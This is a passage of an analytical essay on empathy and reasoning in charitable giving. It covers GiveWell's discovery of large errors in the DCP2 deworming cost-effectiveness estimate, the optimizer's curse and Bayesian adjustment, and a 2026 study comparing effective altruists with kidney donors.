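Singer thinks evolution explains the difference. Our ancestors lived in small groups where people could kill only at close range, so we have a strong reaction against pushing someone to his death and none against pulling a switch. He argues that we should set this reaction aside, because how people killed a million years ago has no bearing on what is right. He thinks the judgement that remains, that five deaths are worse than one, comes from reason.

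The philosopher Selim Berker replied in "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009). To discredit the reaction against pushing, Singer and Greene need the premise that it makes no moral difference whether we kill someone with our hands or from a distance. Brain scans can't establish this premise, and Singer and Greene believe it because it seems true to them on reflection, which makes it a moral intuition like the one they want to discard. Berker argues that once we accept the premise, we can reject the reaction without looking at anyone's brain. The appeal to evolution could also discredit our belief that death and pain are bad, because evolution presumably influenced that belief too.

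Greene later accepted that science can't settle moral questions without moral premises, but he pointed out that we can still learn something new from it. A study might show, for example, that defendants' race affects jurors' verdicts. Everyone in the courtroom already claims to believe that race is irrelevant to guilt, so the study doesn't have to prove this to show that they are failing to act on it.

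That seems the right way to think about the disease problem. Almost nobody believes that a programme becomes better when an official says "200 saved" instead of "400 die", so a choice that depends on the wording is hard to defend under any moral theory. Physical contact is less obviously irrelevant, and some people who think it is irrelevant still object to pushing the man because that uses him as a means of stopping the trolley. Closeness is even harder to dismiss, since many people think parents should put their own children first. Bloom's argument is therefore strongest against the influence of wording and photographs, and much weaker against loyalty to family.

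Bloom would probably not object to this point. In 2016 the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Steven Pinker asked him whether his earlier book on morality acknowledged that psychology can't tell us what is right. He answered that the point was "so screamingly obvious that I never thought to explicitly write it down". They quoted him in a letter to The New York Review of Books that replied to Tamsin Shaw's essay on psychologists and torture.

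Shaw had warned that people who thoroughly distrust their quick emotional reactions might have nothing to guide them morally in a crisis. Some psychologists had felt physically sick when they learned that colleagues had helped the American military with brutal interrogations, and she imagined the experts dismissing this as an unreliable gut response. Haidt and Pinker asked seven of the psychologists named in her essay whether they would dismiss it, and all seven said no. But several added that people had once felt sick at the thought of vaccination and interracial marriage. Haidt and Pinker concluded that revulsion can be a sign that something needs moral scrutiny, but that we have to use reasoning to judge it.

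A warning of that kind would be useful to someone making a decision from a spreadsheet. Someone who feels sick at the idea of spending customers' deposits may not be able to say what is wrong with the calculation, but he has a reason to stop and look for what it leaves out.

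## A charity estimate that was wrong by a factor of about a hundred

In 2011, staff at GiveWell had a milder reaction of this kind to a published number. GiveWell researches charities and recommends those it thinks do the most good for the money. A major report on global health had estimated that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per year of healthy life gained. That would have made deworming one of the best bargains in the world, but it didn't fit what GiveWell's staff knew about the treatment, and another study had put the cost at $280. After months of writing to the scholars involved, they got the original spreadsheet and found five errors in it. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* explains that correcting them raised the estimate to $326.43, about 96 times the published figure.

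The report, *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), came from a joint project of the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two American bodies. Its chapter on worms had 18 authors, many of them leading experts. An article in The Lancet and several charity evaluators, including GiveWell, cited the $3.41 figure. According to the published figures, a dollar spent on deworming did as much for health as $34 spent on family planning or $90 spent on drug-resistant tuberculosis. After the correction, deworming was about as cost-effective as treating drug-resistant tuberculosis. A donor who ignored the photographs in charity appeals and followed the published ranking would have chosen deworming because of an error.

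### How the sum works

The healthy years in such estimates are disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. Health researchers give each condition a disability weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for death. Blindness had a weight of 0.6, so curing one blind person for a year would gain 0.6 of a healthy year. To find the cost of gaining a whole one by deworming, the makers of the spreadsheet went through these steps:

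1. They started with a group of schoolchildren who would all get the pill, and multiplied their number by a fixed cost per child.
2. They estimated how many of the children had each symptom of infection, using one paper's figures for six large regions.
3. They applied a single figure for how well the drug works, and assumed that a cured child stays well for exactly a year, because children catch worms again.
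4. They multiplied the number of children cured of each symptom by its disability weight, and added up the results.
5. They divided the cost by the total.

Some of the estimate's inputs can't come from field data and have to be judged, such as how bad each symptom is, which effects to count and how long they last. The estimate left out lasting damage to children who go untreated. GiveWell thought this was deliberate, not a mistake, but including the damage lowered the corrected cost from $326 to $138. Jonah Sinick, a volunteer, made his own estimate with cheaper pills and got about $83. GiveWell's best guess was $30 to $80, so it thought the corrected figure was too high.

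Nearly all the benefit in the original spreadsheet came from curing one symptom, a mental impairment caused by roundworm. Its disability weight was 0.463, not far below the weight for blindness, although the official description was a loss of 5 to 10 IQ points. GiveWell found this odd and did a rough check. If the spreadsheet was right, Latin American schoolchildren were losing 11.2 million healthy years to the symptom every year. The official figure for all the harm from roundworm in those children was 31,000 years.

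| What went wrong | In the spreadsheet | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children at risk of impairment counted as already impaired | 100% of those at risk | 5% of those at risk |
| Figures per million children applied to a smaller group | 45,060 among 208,530 children | 45,060 among 1,000,000 children |
| Wrong weight for impairment from roundworm | 0.463 | 0.024 |
| Wrong weight for impairment from whipworm | 0.116 to 0.138 | 0.024 |
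| Wrong duration for dysentery from whipworm | 0.05 years | 1 year |

The spreadsheet listed 216 of every thousand Latin American children as having the roundworm impairment. Multiplying that by a weight of 0.463 gives 100 healthy years to gain. The correct numbers are about two children and a weight of 0.024, or 0.05 of a year. The estimated benefit from curing this symptom was therefore nearly two thousand times too large. The final cost estimate changed by much less, because curing other symptoms also does some good and because the mistake about dysentery had made deworming look worse than it was.

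When GiveWell checked the spreadsheet, it at first found only four of the five errors, and it made substantial mistakes of its own when it added the long-term effects. An outside reader who worked through GiveWell's spreadsheets in a post for GiveWell (2013) found a couple more errors, though none as serious.

### Why nobody noticed

GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* points out that people in aid can use a completely wrong figure indefinitely because donors never see what their money did. An engineer who underestimated the load on a bridge by a factor of a hundred would find out. An expert on worms would also find it hard to compare a cost per DALY with anything they know from experience. They would probably have spotted the errors if they had seen the spreadsheet, but they would have had to obtain it first.

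The error matters for Bloom's argument because a figure based on a misread table is no better a guide than a feeling prompted by a photograph. A calculation has the advantage that other people can check it and find the mistake, which they can't do with a donor's pity. But nobody could check the $3.41 figure this way until GiveWell had the spreadsheet.

The usual precaution of allowing for waste would not have corrected the error. In 2010, Will Crouch, a founder of effective altruism who now goes by William MacAskill, had recommended the charity Deworm the World based on the published figure. He allowed for the possibility that it wasted all the money it didn't spend on its main programmes, about a quarter of the total. This raised the cost only from $3.40 to $4.60, but the correct figure was nearly a hundred times the published one.

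GiveWell concluded that explicit estimates should play a fairly small part in its choices. Crouch welcomed the investigation but thought it showed the need for more research on cost-effectiveness, since simple checks had improved an estimate so much. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, pointed out that the $3.5 million grant behind the report was tiny compared with the billions spent on aid, and suggested paying independent teams to look for errors in the most highly rated estimates. GiveWell has since moved somewhat towards Crouch's view. It now compares most programmes with giving cash to poor people and generally looks for ones that do at least ten times as much good per dollar.

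### The trouble with picking the winner

Deworming ranked second among all the health programmes in the 2006 report, which was itself a reason for suspicion. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. This is because an option is more likely to come top if its estimate happens to be too high.

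*Optimizer's curse* quotes the simplest case, in which three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the highest estimate is about two standard deviations too high, according to Muehlhauser (2011) in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one can then rank first on its true value. Smith and Winkler at first overstated this reduction because of a mistake in their simulation. For options one standard deviation apart, they reported an average disappointment of 0.22, then corrected it to 0.54 (2007).

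Choosing the top-ranked programme makes mistakes like the swapped disability weights more dangerous, even though random error of this sort didn't cause them. If a mistake had made deworming look a hundred times worse, deworming would have dropped to the bottom of the list, and few people would have funded it or checked the estimate. Crouch warned that people who look only for errors that flatter a programme can become too pessimistic about it.

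### Karnofsky's remedy

A few weeks before GiveWell reported the deworming errors, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed a way to correct estimates that look too good. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each giving the site's average score of 3.66. If we do the same for the restaurants, the first gets 3.97 and the second 4.70.

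For charities, the equivalent of the imaginary reviews is a prior, which is what we would expect of a programme before seeing its estimate. We then average the prior and the estimate, weighting each by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, so that the less uncertain one counts more.

Suppose a donor expects a typical programme to do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. She has a rough estimate of 10 for one programme, with a standard deviation of 3, and a careful estimate of 3 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The prior has a weight of 1, the rough estimate 1/9 and the careful estimate 4. As shares of the total, this gives:

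| Programme | Estimate | Share for the prior | Share for the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimate | 10 | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 |
| Careful estimate | 3 | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 |

The programme that looked more than three times as good now looks worse than the other. Smith and Winkler had proposed much the same remedy, although Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) notes that Karnofsky didn't mention their optimizer's curse directly.

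The remedy can also protect donors from extravagant promises, because a fundraiser gains nothing by making bigger claims without better evidence. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the uncertainty about a claim is as large as the claim itself. A promise of 10 units then has an adjusted value of about 0.1, and a promise of 1,000 units about 0.001.

But the result depends heavily on how much the donor thinks programmes differ. If she thinks some are far better than others and gives her prior a standard deviation of 3, the adjusted values are 5.5 and 2.9, and the rough estimate is again the higher. The order changes at a standard deviation of 1.5. BeerAdvocate can calculate the average score across all the beers on its site, but nobody has such a list for charities. Karnofsky asks whether a deworming charity should be grouped with other deworming charities,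 with health charities or with charities in general, and admits that none of these averages exist.

He also says that he trusts his intuitions about such cases more than the formula, so a method meant to replace gut feeling partly relies on it. These intuitions aren't empathy, because being suspicious of a charity that looks like an amazing bargain doesn't depend on who would be helped.

### Deworming since 2011

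GiveWell kept recommending deworming, but mainly because it might raise children's incomes as adults. The evidence came from a trial in Kenya, in which researchers followed children for about twenty years. Those who had received extra years of treatment later earned and spent about 11 per cent more on average, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. SoGive's *Economic losers*, a review of the evidence, calls the way deworming might raise earnings a "black box".

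In 2015 the economist Angus Deaton was one of several scholars who responded to an essay by Peter Singer on effective altruism. Deaton pointed out that Deworm the World was fourth on GiveWell's list of top charities, although the latest review by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, contradicted the case for it. He thought the most likely explanation was that deworming works better in some places than in others, depending on factors such as climate and how people dispose of human waste. Singer replied that GiveWell had explained why the review didn't directly challenge its recommendation, and he left readers to judge.

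Singer had a point, because a review of other outcomes can't show what happens to earnings twenty years later. But if deworming does little for children's health in most places, it is harder to explain why it would make them richer. GiveWell already accepted much of Deaton's argument about place. GiveWell (2017) describes dividing the Kenyan result by roughly ten because worms were less common elsewhere, and by another ten out of "more subjective conservatism". Together, these deliberate adjustments reduce the estimated benefit about a hundredfold, which is about as much as the old errors had inflated it.

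The second reduction is a version of Karnofsky's remedy. Cohen reports in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* that GiveWell's prior was that deworming had raised incomes in the Kenyan trial by about 1 per cent. The trial found about 10 per cent, and GiveWell settled on 1.4 per cent. This gave the trial about 4 per cent of the weight. Deworming could still look worthwhile because the pills are cheap and GiveWell assumed the extra income would last 40 years.

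The Happier Lives Institute, which looks for cost-effective ways to increase happiness, challenged that last assumption in 2022. Its *Deworming and decay* calculates from the Kenyan data that the benefit shrinks by about 12 per cent a year, which would reduce the total by 60 per cent and put nearly all the recommended deworming charities below GiveWell's bar. The institute also asked what the point of the analysis was if GiveWell's prior beliefs determined nearly all of the result.

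GiveWell accepted that it should allow for some decline, but reduced its estimate by only 10 per cent. Cohen gave equal weight to two interpretations of the data, one in which the benefit really fades and one in which the differences between surveys are due to chance. He called this weighting "highly subjective". The reduction was also small because GiveWell had already marked the trial's result down so far that a decline within it couldn't change much.

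SoGive had a different objection, which was that some of the people who earned more might have done so at others' expense, for example by getting a job that someone else would have had. It estimated that deworming was 6 to 10 times as good as giving cash, while GiveWell estimated 12 to 19 times.

In August 2022, GiveWell removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities because their results were too uncertain, according to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*. In a statement quoted by Evidence Action, which runs Deworm the World, GiveWell said its opinion of deworming's cost-effectiveness hadn't changed. So GiveWell was no longer ranking charities by estimated cost-effectiveness alone, which Karnofsky had advised against eleven years earlier.

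By 2025, deworming was no longer a priority. GiveWell (2025) describes a $1.4 million grant that continued support in four Nigerian states and paid for a final year in Kenya and part of Pakistan. The programme had reduced the need for further treatment in Kenya, where the share of children with soil-transmitted worms had fallen from about 32 per cent to 6 per cent.

In January 2026, GiveWell published a review of about $10 million it had given for deworming in India. Government figures showed that coverage had risen from about 55 to 80 per cent of children. If the charity's help had caused all of that increase, the grants would have been about 25 times as good as giving cash. But coverage might have risen anyway, and two sets of surveys disagreed about how far infections had fallen. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) gives a best guess of 8 times, with a one-in-four chance that the true figure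 is below 2 and the same chance that it is above 16. GiveWell admitted that it hadn't paid for surveys before the work began, which would have made the effect easier to measure.

New results from Kenya may raise the estimate again. *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming* reports that the children of people who had been in the treatment group were 23 per cent less likely to die before age five. That is a much bigger benefit than a slightly higher income, but it comes from the same trial, so it doesn't answer Deaton's doubt about whether the results would hold elsewhere.

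Most of the money now goes to programs other than deworming. GiveWell (2026) lists malaria, vaccination, malnutrition and safe water as its largest areas in 2025. It directed $427 million in its latest reporting year, and estimates that this will save 86,000 lives (GiveWell, 2026). *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that in November 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures raised the total they had committed to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. An error like the one in the deworming spreadsheet could now misdirect far more money than in 2011.

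### Who decides what a life is worth

Even a spreadsheet with no errors would need moral weights to compare different kinds of benefit. Suppose $100,000 can either prevent 20 deaths or double the incomes of 1,500 very poor people for a year. If preventing a death is worth 50 of those doublings, preventing the deaths is worth 1,000 doublings, so raising incomes does more good. If it is worth 100, preventing the deaths is worth 2,000 doublings and does more good.

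For years GiveWell relied on its own staff to set these weights. It then commissioned the research organisation IDinsight to ask people who might receive aid. IDinsight's survey, published in 2019, covered about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya. Respondents valued saving lives, relative to raising incomes, more than GiveWell had, and they valued young children's lives especially highly. Some chose saving a life over any number of cash transfers. In 2020 GiveWell set new weights, based 60 per cent on donors' views, 30 per cent on the survey and 10 per cent on its staff's views.

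People probably can't answer these questions without some feeling for what it is like to lose a child or go hungry. Bloom can accept this, since he doesn't object to understanding other people's lives. The weights also keep feelings out of the stage where they do most harm. People decide what a child's life is worth before they know which child a programme will save, then apply the same figure to every child, whether or not anyone has seen their photographs.

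Even so, the people whose lives are at stake have half as much say as the donors. Deaton complained in 2015 that nobody asks the world's poor whether they want to be the objects of effective altruism, and said polls showed that Africans had other priorities. The IDinsight survey partly addresses his complaint, but it asked people to choose between longer lives and higher incomes, so someone who most wanted honest police had no way to say so.

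### What the spreadsheet leaves out

Deaton's larger objection is that poverty is a political problem. "It is an illusion that lives can be bought like cars," he wrote. In his view, children die because governments neglect their health systems and people distrust those governments, and aid can make both problems worse. His example was Rwanda, where he said President Paul Kagame kept more children alive in exchange for foreign support that helped him stay in power. A cost-effectiveness estimate would count the children's survival but not the effect on Rwandan politics. Deaton tells students who want to help that they should go to Washington or London and campaign against the arms trade and unfair trade deals.

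Acemoglu worries that when charities do a government's job, such as providing health care, citizens have less reason to trust the state or hold it to account, and the state may never learn to do the work. He also thinks nobody can measure how a charity affects economic development, which has done more than anything else to lift people out of poverty. A human rights group such as Amnesty International might do more good than a vaccine programme by helping to change a bad government, but it will never have a reliable cost per life saved.

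GiveWell's own records show how little anyone knows about Acemoglu's first worry. Deworm the World mostly helps governments run their own programmes, so it could be strengthening them. But Indian officials told GiveWell that their health and education departments wouldn't hold their regular joint meetings unless the charity organised them. GiveWell estimated a 65 per cent chance that Kenya's government would do at least some deworming in 2028 if the charity left and nobody replaced it. It said it had little information about what happens to programmes after its funding ends.

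Singer answered that effective altruists would support political reform if its expected value was higher. That defends the aim but doesn't solve the problem of measurement, and Karnofsky's remedy makes that problem harder. Any estimate for Amnesty would be extremely rough, so the remedy would pull it close to the prior, while an estimate from a good trial of mosquito nets would change little. Donors who protect themselves against bad estimates will therefore tend to favour whatever is easy to measure, which is what Acemoglu fears. They could avoid this by starting with a higher prior for political work, but Acemoglu and GiveWell would probably disagree about how high it should be.

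An essay in The New Atlantis goes further and defends the feelings themselves. It compares empathy, guilt and the tendency to care more about what is nearby to market prices, which coordinate people without anyone needing to understand the whole market. Someone who notices that the family next door is in trouble knows things about them that no philanthropist in China does. This is a good argument for helping neighbours, but prices are useful because they change with supply and demand. When Newtown had more presents than it could store, people's sympathy didn't fall, and they kept sending more. The argument is weaker still for a distant child in an advertisement, because the donor knows only what the charity chose to show.

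The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks donors should let the numbers inform their judgement. Many critics, in his view, assume that donors must either obey the numbers or ignore them. Some comparisons are hard, he argues, but not all are. For example, one charity trains a guide dog for $50,000, while another could restore the sight of someone with trachoma, an eye infection, for $50. He argues that people who reject such comparisons need to offer a way of choosing that would have better results.

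His example still works with an error as large as the one in the worm spreadsheet. If restoring someone's sight really cost a hundred times more, it would cost $5,000, and the price of one dog would still restore the sight of ten people. Deworming's published advantage over family planning was only 34 to 1, and the corrections eliminated it. So a donor should compare the gap between two programmes with the size of the mistakes people make in such estimates. After reading about the errors, the philosopher Nick Beckstead was still 70 per cent confident that simple mistakes had not thrown another highly rated estimate in the 2006 report off by a factor of ten.

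People easily forget how uncertain an estimate is when it reaches them as a single figure. The New Atlantis essay divides the price of a manor house that an effective altruist organisation bought near Oxford by GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 to save a life with mosquito nets, and concludes that the money could have saved 3,458 people. Nobody knows the cost of saving a life to four digits. When one programme looks a thousand times better than another, a donor has a strong reason to choose it even if she cares more about the other. When it looks only twice as good, the ranking may be wrong, and she gives up much less by choosing the one she cares about.

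## Kidney donors and effective altruists compared

Donors who compare charities by the numbers may be unusual. In the 2014 Boston Review forum, Peter Singer gave his impression that effective altruists are not especially empathic and respond more to numbers than to stories. He wrote that many had backgrounds in mathematics or computing and that they rarely mentioned being emotionally moved. He thought they had cognitive empathy and probably some emotional empathy, but used reasoning to decide what to do.

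Psychologists had hardly studied effective altruists when Singer wrote this. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, January 2026) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and 176 people who were in neither group. A few of the kidney donors had also donated part of their liver or bone marrow. Organ donors make a good comparison because they also help strangers at great personal sacrifice, but most don't belong to a movement that tells them to calculate.

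The researchers found the effective altruists online, partly through Singer's Twitter account, and the organ donors through a university laboratory that keeps in touch with them. Effective altruists said they gave about 15.6 per cent of their income to charity, organ donors 10.5 per cent and the comparison group 3.7 per cent, but nobody checked these figures. Participants also said what share of their time they spent volunteering, and the effective altruists' average was 24 per cent. That would be 41 hours a week, so some people must have exaggerated or misunderstood the question.

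### Which group scored higher on what

Everyone took the same long survey. This table shows how many standard deviations the average effective altruist and the average organ donor scored from the comparison group's average. A difference of 0.5 means the average altruist or donor scored higher than about 69 per cent of the comparison group.

| Measure | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|
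| Enjoying difficult thinking | +0.54 | no reliable difference |
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | +0.52 | −0.40 |
| Problems about chance and evidence | +0.52 | +0.42 |
| Concern for people in trouble | no reliable difference | +0.45 |
| Awareness of one's own emotions | no reliable difference | +0.48 |
| Recognising the emotion a remark would cause | −0.69 | no reliable difference |
| Low callousness and manipulativeness | no reliable difference | +0.98 |
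| Going to pieces in emergencies | no reliable difference | −0.68 |
| Choosing effective charities | +0.73 | +0.48 |

In one of the puzzles, a racquet and a ball cost $110 together, and the racquet costs $100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs $10, but it costs $5. Organ donors made this kind of mistake more often than the comparison group, but they did better on problems such as whether a fair coin is more likely to land tails after five heads. So they don't seem to be poor reasoners in general.

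The results support Singer's impression about feeling fairly well. Effective altruists reported about as much concern for others as ordinary people and less than organ donors. There is less support for his belief that they have cognitive empathy. In one test, people chose which of five emotions each of 100 remarks, such as "I forgot your birthday", would cause in the listener. Effective altruists were clearly worse at this than the comparison group. But 43 per cent of them came from Africa, Asia, South America or Europe outside Britain, compared with 23 per cent of the comparison group, so some may have been working in a second language. Guessing how someone will take a remark is also different from understanding what it is like to be poor.

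Effective altruists scored a standard deviation above the comparison group on a questionnaire about putting effectiveness first, with statements such as "Helping one person is less valuable than helping two people to the same extent". This is weak evidence that they are motivated by how many people they can help, because the statements express the movement's own principles and the researchers recruited people who said they belonged to it. Organ donors agreed with such statements less than ordinary people did.

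That may be because some of the statements involve leaving somebody out. One is that it is right not to help one person if that makes it possible to help more. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 kidney donors with 58 other people and found that the donors believed more strongly in helping everyone impartially, but no more strongly in harming some people to benefit others.

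When the organ donors chose between charities, though, they behaved more like effective altruists. The survey offered 16 pairs of charities. In each pair, one charity saves lives abroad, for example by supplying mosquito nets, and the other is an American charity that does something less urgent, such as sending craft kits to veterans. The researchers promised to give a dollar to each participant's choice in one of the pairs. The organ donors and the effective altruists both chose the life-saving charities more often than the comparison group did, and the difference between donors and altruists was small enough to be due to chance.

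The test was easy because the participants weren't giving away their own dollar. GiveWell has recommended all four of the life-saving charities, so many effective altruists would have recognised the names and not had to work anything out.

### What went with effective giving inside each group

Comparing averages can't show whether the more empathic members of a group give better or worse than the others. Law and his colleagues therefore combined each person's results into one score for empathy and one for reasoning. For each group, they used regression to estimate how strongly each score went with seven measures of altruism when the other score stayed the same. Four of the seven were:

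| Measure of altruism | Score | Effective altruists | Organ donors | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing effective charities | Empathy | 0.32 | 0.33 | – |
| | Reasoning | 0.41 | 0.28 | – |
| Approving of help for distant strangers | Empathy | 0.29 | – | – |
| | Reasoning | 0.42 | – | 0.28 |
| Willingness to make sacrifices for strangers | Empathy | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| | Reasoning | 0.21 | – | – |
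| Share of income donated | Empathy | – | – | 0.25 |
| | Reasoning | −0.31 | – | −0.20 |

A coefficient of 0.32 means that people one standard deviation higher in empathy were about a third of a standard deviation higher in choosing effective charities. A dash means there was no reliable link. Across all 21 regressions, empathy was linked to more altruism in nine and reasoning in seven. Empathy was never reliably linked to less altruism, but reasoning was in three regressions, all on the money or time that people said they gave. Law and his colleagues suggest that good reasoners may think harder about what else they could do with the money, or that reasoning affects where people give more than how much they give.

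The researchers conclude that arguments against empathy "may be misguided". The comparison group of ordinary people gives this conclusion the least support. In that group, empathy was practically unrelated to choosing effective charities (0.03) or to approving of someone who helped distant strangers instead of a person closer to home (−0.05). These were the two measures that set a nearby cause against a more effective one far away. In one story about distant strangers, someone with $300 could feed one hungry friend for a month or three hungry people in Africa. Reasoning did predict whether ordinary people approved of feeding the three.

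More empathic people in the comparison group did donate a larger share of their income. They were also more generous in a task where they chose between options such as $54 for themselves or $80 for someone else. The paper counts this task as a measure of impartial and effective altruism, but the other person was always a friend, relative or acquaintance the participant had named. So the results suggest that, for ordinary people, feeling has more to do with how much they give and reasoning with where they think the money should go, which is consistent with Bloom's argument.

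The strongest links were among the effective altruists, and careless answers might explain some of them. Of the 206 people who completed the survey as effective altruists, the researchers excluded 87 for failing attention checks or sharing an internet address with another participant. They excluded only one of the 66 organ donors. Suppose a few people who answered at random to collect the $15 payment still got through. They would do badly on the reasoning problems and choose effective charities only about half the time. They would also look unusually callous, because most people firmly reject statements such as "I enjoy manipulating other people's feelings", while people answering at random would often agree with them. Their answers would be enough to link both reasoning and callousness scores with effective giving. If they also set the slider for income donated near the middle, poor reasoners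 would appear to be the most generous.

Random answers would also explain why effective altruists did so badly at matching remarks to emotions, and why that test predicted effective choices well among them but not in the other two groups. There is no proof that this happened, and it can't be the whole explanation, because empathy and reasoning both predicted effective choices among the organ donors, where almost nobody failed the checks.

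### Empathy and reasoning together

Law and his colleagues also explored whether each ability matters more when the other is high or low. The level of the other ability seemed to make a difference in five of the 21 comparisons, but not always in the same direction.

When effective altruists chose between charities, empathy helped the weaker reasoners but did little for the stronger ones. The coefficients imply a link of about 0.54 between empathy and effective choices for people one standard deviation below average in reasoning, and about −0.11 for people one standard deviation above. This pattern fits Bloom's view that someone who reasons well doesn't need empathy.

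In the comparison group, people with more empathy cared less about effectiveness if they were weaker reasoners and more if they were stronger ones. Bloom could cite the result for weaker reasoners and his critics the result for stronger ones, but both are weak evidence. Empathy, reasoning and their combination together explained only 4 per cent of the differences in how much people cared about effectiveness.

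According to the paper's abstract, the two abilities combined "often" predict the strongest willingness to help impartially and effectively, but having both gave an extra benefit in only three of the 21 comparisons. At least one of these results also looks wrong. In the earlier analysis, reasoning strongly predicted whether effective altruists approved of helping distant strangers (0.42). After the researchers added the combined effect, that coefficient fell to −0.15, even though the combined effect was almost exactly zero and adding it should have changed very little.

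The paper's description of the reasoning score seems to contain another error. It says the score combines enjoyment of thinking, open-mindedness, the problems about chance and evidence, and *empathic concern*, which is also in the empathy score. If the reasoning score did include empathic concern, some of its apparent effect would be due to that concern. But the preliminary analysis grouped the other three measures with people's ratings of their own reasoning ability, so the researchers probably used those ratings and typed the wrong abbreviation. They have published their data, so anyone can check.

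### Does this refute Bloom?

The empathy score averages four measures: empathic concern, awareness of one's own emotions, and low scores on two scales of psychopathy. None of these measures feeling what other people feel, which is what Bloom objects to. People high in empathic concern say they feel tender towards the less fortunate and protective of people who are taken advantage of, which is close to what Bloom calls compassion. If this concern helps people give well when they also reason well, that supports his case for rational compassion.

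The psychopathy scales have a different problem. One includes items about whether "Making a lot of money is my most important goal" and whether looking out for oneself is a top priority. Unsurprisingly, people who say no to these are more generous. The other scale includes items about being bored and losing interest in tasks, which have little to do with empathy in any sense.

A separate questionnaire did use the word "empathy", asking how much of it people felt for those in distant countries, such as parents who can't afford the birthday present their child wants. In the effective altruist and comparison groups, people who reported more empathy were more willing to make sacrifices for strangers, even after the researchers controlled for the other measures. But the questionnaire didn't define the word, and many people use it to mean compassion.

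The study is also correlational. Empathy may lead people to give, but people who give may also come to think of themselves as caring, or a religious upbringing might encourage both. Law and his colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out. They had hoped for 319 people in each group but had only 65 organ donors, which gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.34. Many of the dashes in the donors' column may therefore represent real links that were too weak to detect reliably in so small a group. The donors were also older than the comparison group, with an average age of 53 rather than 37, although the general pattern was the same when the researchers used a more closely matched group.

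The results do count against a different suspicion, raised by the Sheri Summers case, that tender-hearted people will always favour whoever is close. Among effective altruists and organ donors, the more tender-hearted chose the distant, life-saving charities more often. However, the survey described each charity in a few sentences and did not name anyone the charity helped, so a tender-hearted person may choose mosquito nets from a list and still move Sheri up the queue after hearing her voice.

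Bloom co-wrote a 2024 paper on people who had pledged to give to effective charities. Law and his colleagues cite it as evidence that such donors have both stronger reasoning and richer emotional abilities than others. Those emotional abilities don't conflict with Bloom's argument, because he has always wanted donors to care.

### Watching a stranger in pain

Earlier brain research on kidney donors examined something closer to empathy in Bloom's sense. It comes from the laboratory of Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University who also worked on the 2026 study. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, 2019) studied 29 people who had given a kidney to a stranger and 28 who hadn't. Fewer than 350 Americans a year donate this way.

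Each participant briefly met a stranger, then lay in a scanner and watched a device press painfully on the stranger's thumbnail. They watched again after the researchers asked them to imagine how the stranger felt. Finally, the device pressed on their own thumbnail. The researchers trained a computer program to detect from a participant's brain activity when that participant was in pain, then tested whether it could also detect when the same person was watching the stranger in pain. They also did the reverse, training the program on activity from watching and testing it on activity from the participant's own pain. The more accurate the program was, the more alike the two patterns of activity must have been.

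The patterns for their own pain and the stranger's were more alike in the kidney donors than in ordinary people, including in the anterior insula, the region from the football study. The donors' brains also responded more similarly to their own fear and the stranger's in the seconds before the pain. When the researchers asked everyone to imagine the stranger's feelings, the difference between the groups disappeared for pain but remained for fear. So ordinary people could apparently share a stranger's pain as much as the donors did, but were less inclined to do it unasked. This fits Zaki's view that empathy often fails because people aren't motivated to feel it.

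Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2018) had already analyzed the same scans in *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress*. They compared 25 donors with 27 other people and also found more overlap in the anterior insula. Because the two papers share their data, their findings don't independently confirm each other.

Participants' self-reports didn't match the scans. Donors and non-donors rated the stranger's pain similarly. The Psychologist, reporting on the 2018 paper, points out that non-donors also rated themselves as empathic as donors did, which casts doubt on research that relies on self-ratings. The same doubt applies to most of the empathy measures in the 2026 study, which are also self-ratings.

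Even the ratings differ between studies. Rhoads and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, tested 347 altruists of six kinds, including 27 people who had won medals for heroic rescues. According to Neuroscience News' *Mapping the Psyche of Extreme Altruists*, these altruists reported no more empathy than other adults, whereas the organ donors in the 2026 study reported more concern.

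If the donors do share strangers' pain more than other people do, it is harder to believe that sharing pain makes us help only people we know. Sharing pain doesn't seem to overwhelm the donors either. The organ donors in the 2026 study were less likely than others to say that they go to pieces in an emergency. They may have what Tania Singer calls healthy empathy rather than empathic distress.

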